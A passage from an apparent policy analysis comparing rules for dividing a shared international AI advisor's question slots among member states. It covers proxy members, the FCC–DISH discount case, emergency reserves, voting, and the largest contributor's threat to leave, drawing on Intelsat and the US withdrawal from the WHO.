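| Adds two proxies | 557 | 500 | 429 | 411 |
| Adds nine proxies | 557 | 500 | 714 | 643 |

With nine proxies, the floors would use up all the slots that the owners had meant to divide by contribution.

The weakness comes from dividing anything equally among members. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, asked which rules stop a group from gaining by moving claims among its own members. If the membership is fixed, mixtures of equal and proportional division do. For example, if A paid part of E's contribution, the two would still have 414 slots between them under the mixed rule. But if claimants can split into several or merge into one, only proportional division prevents such gains. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI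 Governance* (2025) describes a proportional rule of this kind, with voting shares based on use. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, finds that proportional division is also the only rule in a different family that resists both splitting and merging.

Rules that reward splitting can also reduce the allocation of states that genuinely unite. If D and E formed one state, their combined total under the mixed rule would fall from 225 slots to 150.

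Large companies have used proxies to claim benefits meant for small ones. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, auctioned radio frequencies and offered very small businesses a 25 per cent discount. According to the appeals court ruling *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2017), two companies formed 14 and 8 days before the application deadline won 43.5 per cent of the licences. They bid $13.3 billion and asked for $3.3 billion in discounts. DISH, a large television company, had lent them billions, indirectly owned 85 per cent of each and managed their operations.

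The FCC refused the discounts because DISH had *de facto* control of both companies, whatever the formal arrangements. It looked at who chose the managers, who took part in decisions and how the companies bid. The companies had disclosed their links to DISH, so the FCC did not need to prove deception.

The court agreed about the control but sent the case back because the FCC had not warned the companies that they would get no chance to change their agreements. In June 2022, more than seven years after the auction ended, it upheld the refusal again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dish Network Loses Challenge to FCC Ruling in $3 Billion Dispute* (2022).

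The advisor's owners could apply a similar test before admitting a state, asking who would pay its contribution, who would choose the officials handling its requests, and whether it had agreed to coordinate its questions with another member. A minimum contribution would help much less, because if the minimum were 2 per cent, A could pay for 24 proxies and still have 2 per cent left for itself.

A waiting period would limit the damage if the test missed a proxy. New members could receive only a contribution share for their first five years, with no floor or lottery entries. A's bloc would then stay at 315 slots, however many proxies it added. But a genuine newcomer paying 1 per cent would get 4 or 5 slots a year instead of about 87. The owners could let an independent panel shorten the wait for a poor state that was clearly acting for itself.

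Admission rules would not stop A from buying slots from an existing member. E pays 2 per cent of the costs and gets 99 slots under the mixed rule, so A might offer to pay E's contribution in return for choosing E's questions. E would have 20 slots to sell under contribution shares and 200 under equal shares. Publishing who paid each contribution would make such a deal harder to hide, though A could offer E a trade agreement instead.

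### A pandemic after the slots are committed

Now suppose an epidemic begins in E and threatens to spread. E needs answers to 80 urgent questions, but the owners have already committed every regular slot. The advisor has started half of each member's questions, and each member may replace any of its remaining questions.

| | Merit ranking | Contribution shares | Equal shares | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
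| E's unstarted slots | 14 | 10 | 100 | 49 |
| Emergency reserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Urgent questions without a slot | 66 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Under contribution shares, A would have 250 unstarted slots and could lend E the missing 70. It might do so because the disease could reach A. But E would depend on A's goodwill and might have to accept A's terms. Under merit ranking, experts might also have to approve the replacement questions, because they awarded each slot to a particular question.

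Equal shares would cover the emergency, but E would have to give up 80 of its own questions for answers that might protect everyone. The mixed rule would cover it from the reserve without cancelling any questions. The owners could add a reserve to any of the rules. If they took 100 slots for it from the contribution shares, A would give up 50 and E only 2.

A reserve of 10 per cent is the same size as the maximum for discretionary time on Webb, but whether it is worth holding depends on what happens to unused slots. Let *p* be the chance that an emergency will need a particular reserve slot, *v* the value of an urgent answer and *w* the value of an ordinary one. If nobody needs the slot, the owners release it late in the year, when an ordinary answer has lost a fraction *d* of its value. Holding the slot is worthwhile if

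*p*(*v* − *w*) > (1 − *p*)*dw*.

Suppose an urgent answer is worth ten ordinary ones. If unused slots go to waste, *d* is 1, and *p* has to exceed 10 per cent. If the owners release unused slots and only a fifth of their value is lost, *d* is 0.2, and *p* has to exceed about 2 per cent. A pandemic that comes once in 20 years and needs all 100 slots would therefore justify the whole reserve only if the owners released unused slots.

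### What each side would prefer

A would prefer merit ranking, which gives it 557 slots, and B would prefer contribution shares. C, D and E would each do best under equal shares and second best under the mixed rule. If every member had one vote, the mixed rule would beat contribution shares by three to two, and equal shares would then beat the mixed rule by the same margin. If votes were proportional to contributions, A and B would have 75 per cent of them and could block both the mixed rule and equal shares. The members would therefore have to agree on a voting rule before they could decide how to divide the slots.

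A would say that it pays half the costs but gets less than a third of the answers under the mixed rule. It might add that its people outnumber everyone else's. E could reply that its 2 per cent may be a heavier burden for a poor country, and that A can afford other experts while E cannot. E would also value being able to plan around the floor. Under merit ranking, E's 29 slots are only an average and depend on how highly experts from other countries rate its questions.

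A non-member gets nothing in any column of the table. Equal shares could make joining harder, because one newcomer would reduce each existing member from 200 slots to 167. Under contribution shares, a newcomer could bring enough money to pay for its own slots, so the others would have less reason to refuse it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a US-led coalition to build AI that matches humans at nearly all paid work. Countries outside the coalition that agreed not to train the most advanced models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and a share of its equity. Those that refused would lose access to AI-related trade. A non-member might reasonably see this as pressure as well as generosity. Outsiders could at least have access to the shared advisor's emergency reserve.

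### When the largest contributor can leave

A's strongest argument is that it could leave. Researchers who study shared computing have a standard called *sharing incentives*. The version in *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* (2021) requires that each honest participant do at least as well as it would with its own fraction of every resource. *Credit Fairness* (2026) treats sharing incentives as one of three basic requirements, alongside efficiency and strategy-proofness.

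By this standard, A should get at least 500 slots and B at least 250. Equal shares and the mixed rule give both of them less, and merit ranking gives B, C and D less than their fractions. If every member wants more than its fraction, only contribution shares can meet the standard, because the fractions add up to all 1,000 slots.

But A could not take half of the advisor with it. It would have to pay again for things that cost the same however many questions the advisor answers, such as training the model and protecting it from theft. Let *f* be the fraction of the group's budget that goes on these fixed costs, and suppose the rest buys slots at a constant price. A member that pays a fraction *c* of the budget could then run its own advisor with

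1,000 × (*c* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

slots. If *f* is 20 per cent, A could have 375 slots alone, which is better than the 315 it gets under the mixed rule. A would do better by staying only if fixed costs were more than about 27 per cent of the budget. For equal shares, they would have to be more than 37.5 per cent.

The same reasoning gives a limit on equality. Suppose the owners divide a fraction *α* of all 1,000 slots equally among *n* members and the rest by contribution, with no reserve. The largest contributor does at least as well by staying if

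*α* ≤ *f*(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1/*n*)].

| Fixed costs | Slots A could have alone | Largest part A would let the owners divide equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0% |
| 10% | 444 | 19% |
| 20% | 375 | 42% |
| 30% | 286 | 71% |
| 37.5% | 200 | 100% |

E has no such threat, because its 2 per cent would not cover the fixed costs. The other four members would also lose a great deal if A left. With fixed costs of 27 per cent, they could afford only about 315 slots between them, compared with 585 plus the reserve under the mixed rule. They might therefore give A more than was needed to keep it, particularly if A exaggerated how cheaply it could build a good advisor of its own.

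A large contributor may stay for reasons unrelated to slots. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone in the 1960s, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of Intelsat's votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, though important decisions also needed some allied votes. From 1973 its share could not exceed 40 per cent. This is encouraging, but a country may give up votes more easily than answers it wants. Rich countries' support for Intelsat later faded as competing networks appeared and the Cold War ended. If building an advisor became cheaper, A might likewise become less willing to share.

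The newer Forethought proposal gives much more to the largest contributor. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other founders would have 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent of the equity would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Only 5 per cent would therefore be divided equally, while the mixed rule divides half of the regular slots equally. The proposal gives political feasibility as the reason, since the most likely alternative is a project that the United States dominates anyway.

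Threats to leave are sometimes real. The White House's *Executive Order 14155* (2025) began the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), citing payments "far out of proportion" with those of other countries, the WHO's poor response to COVID-19, and other members' political influence. According to the US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, mandatory dues had averaged about $111 million a year and voluntary payments about $570 million. The United States could therefore have stopped more than four-fifths of its payments without leaving, so money was probably not the only reason.

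The order also ended US participation in talks on a pandemic agreement, which shows that a dispute over contributions can weaken emergency preparations. The United States had provided about 20 per cent of the WHO's operating budget and left $278 million in dues unpaid, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The advisor's owners could protect themselves by requiring a year's notice of withdrawal and payment in advance, including each member's share of the emergency reserve.

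### Changing the numbers

Some of these results depend heavily on the invented figures. If A's requests were 20 per cent more likely to succeed than everyone else's, merit ranking would give it about 602 slots instead of 557. E does better under merit ranking than under contribution shares only because it sends 2.9 per cent of the requests and pays 2 per cent of the costs. If its requests succeeded less than about 70 per cent as often as the others', it would do worse under merit ranking. ALMA's regional results suggest this could easily happen to a member with few experienced applicants.

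The danger from proxies hardly depends on the figures used here. A would gain just as much by moving 0.1 per cent of contributions to each proxy as by moving 1 per cent, because its bloc would still pay half. The problem would also remain in a larger group. With 20 members and equal shares, two proxies would raise a bloc from 50 slots to 136.

The limit on equal division depends on how unequal the contributions are. With fixed costs at 20 per cent, A would accept equal division of up to 42 per cent of the slots if it paid 50 per cent of the costs, and up to 75 per cent if it paid 40. Members that wanted more equality could therefore get some of it by taking on more of the costs.

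With the original contributions and the same fixed costs, the owners could keep A in the group by changing the mixed rule. They could keep the reserve of 100 slots, lower the floor to 30 per member, allocate 650 in proportion to contributions and leave 100 for the lottery. A would then get 375 slots, exactly what it could have alone, and B, C, D and E would get 212.5, 147.5, 102 and 63. C would get slightly less than its contribution share, but E would still get more than three times its own. Two proxies would raise the total for A's bloc to about 428 slots, so the owners would still need the control test and the waiting period.
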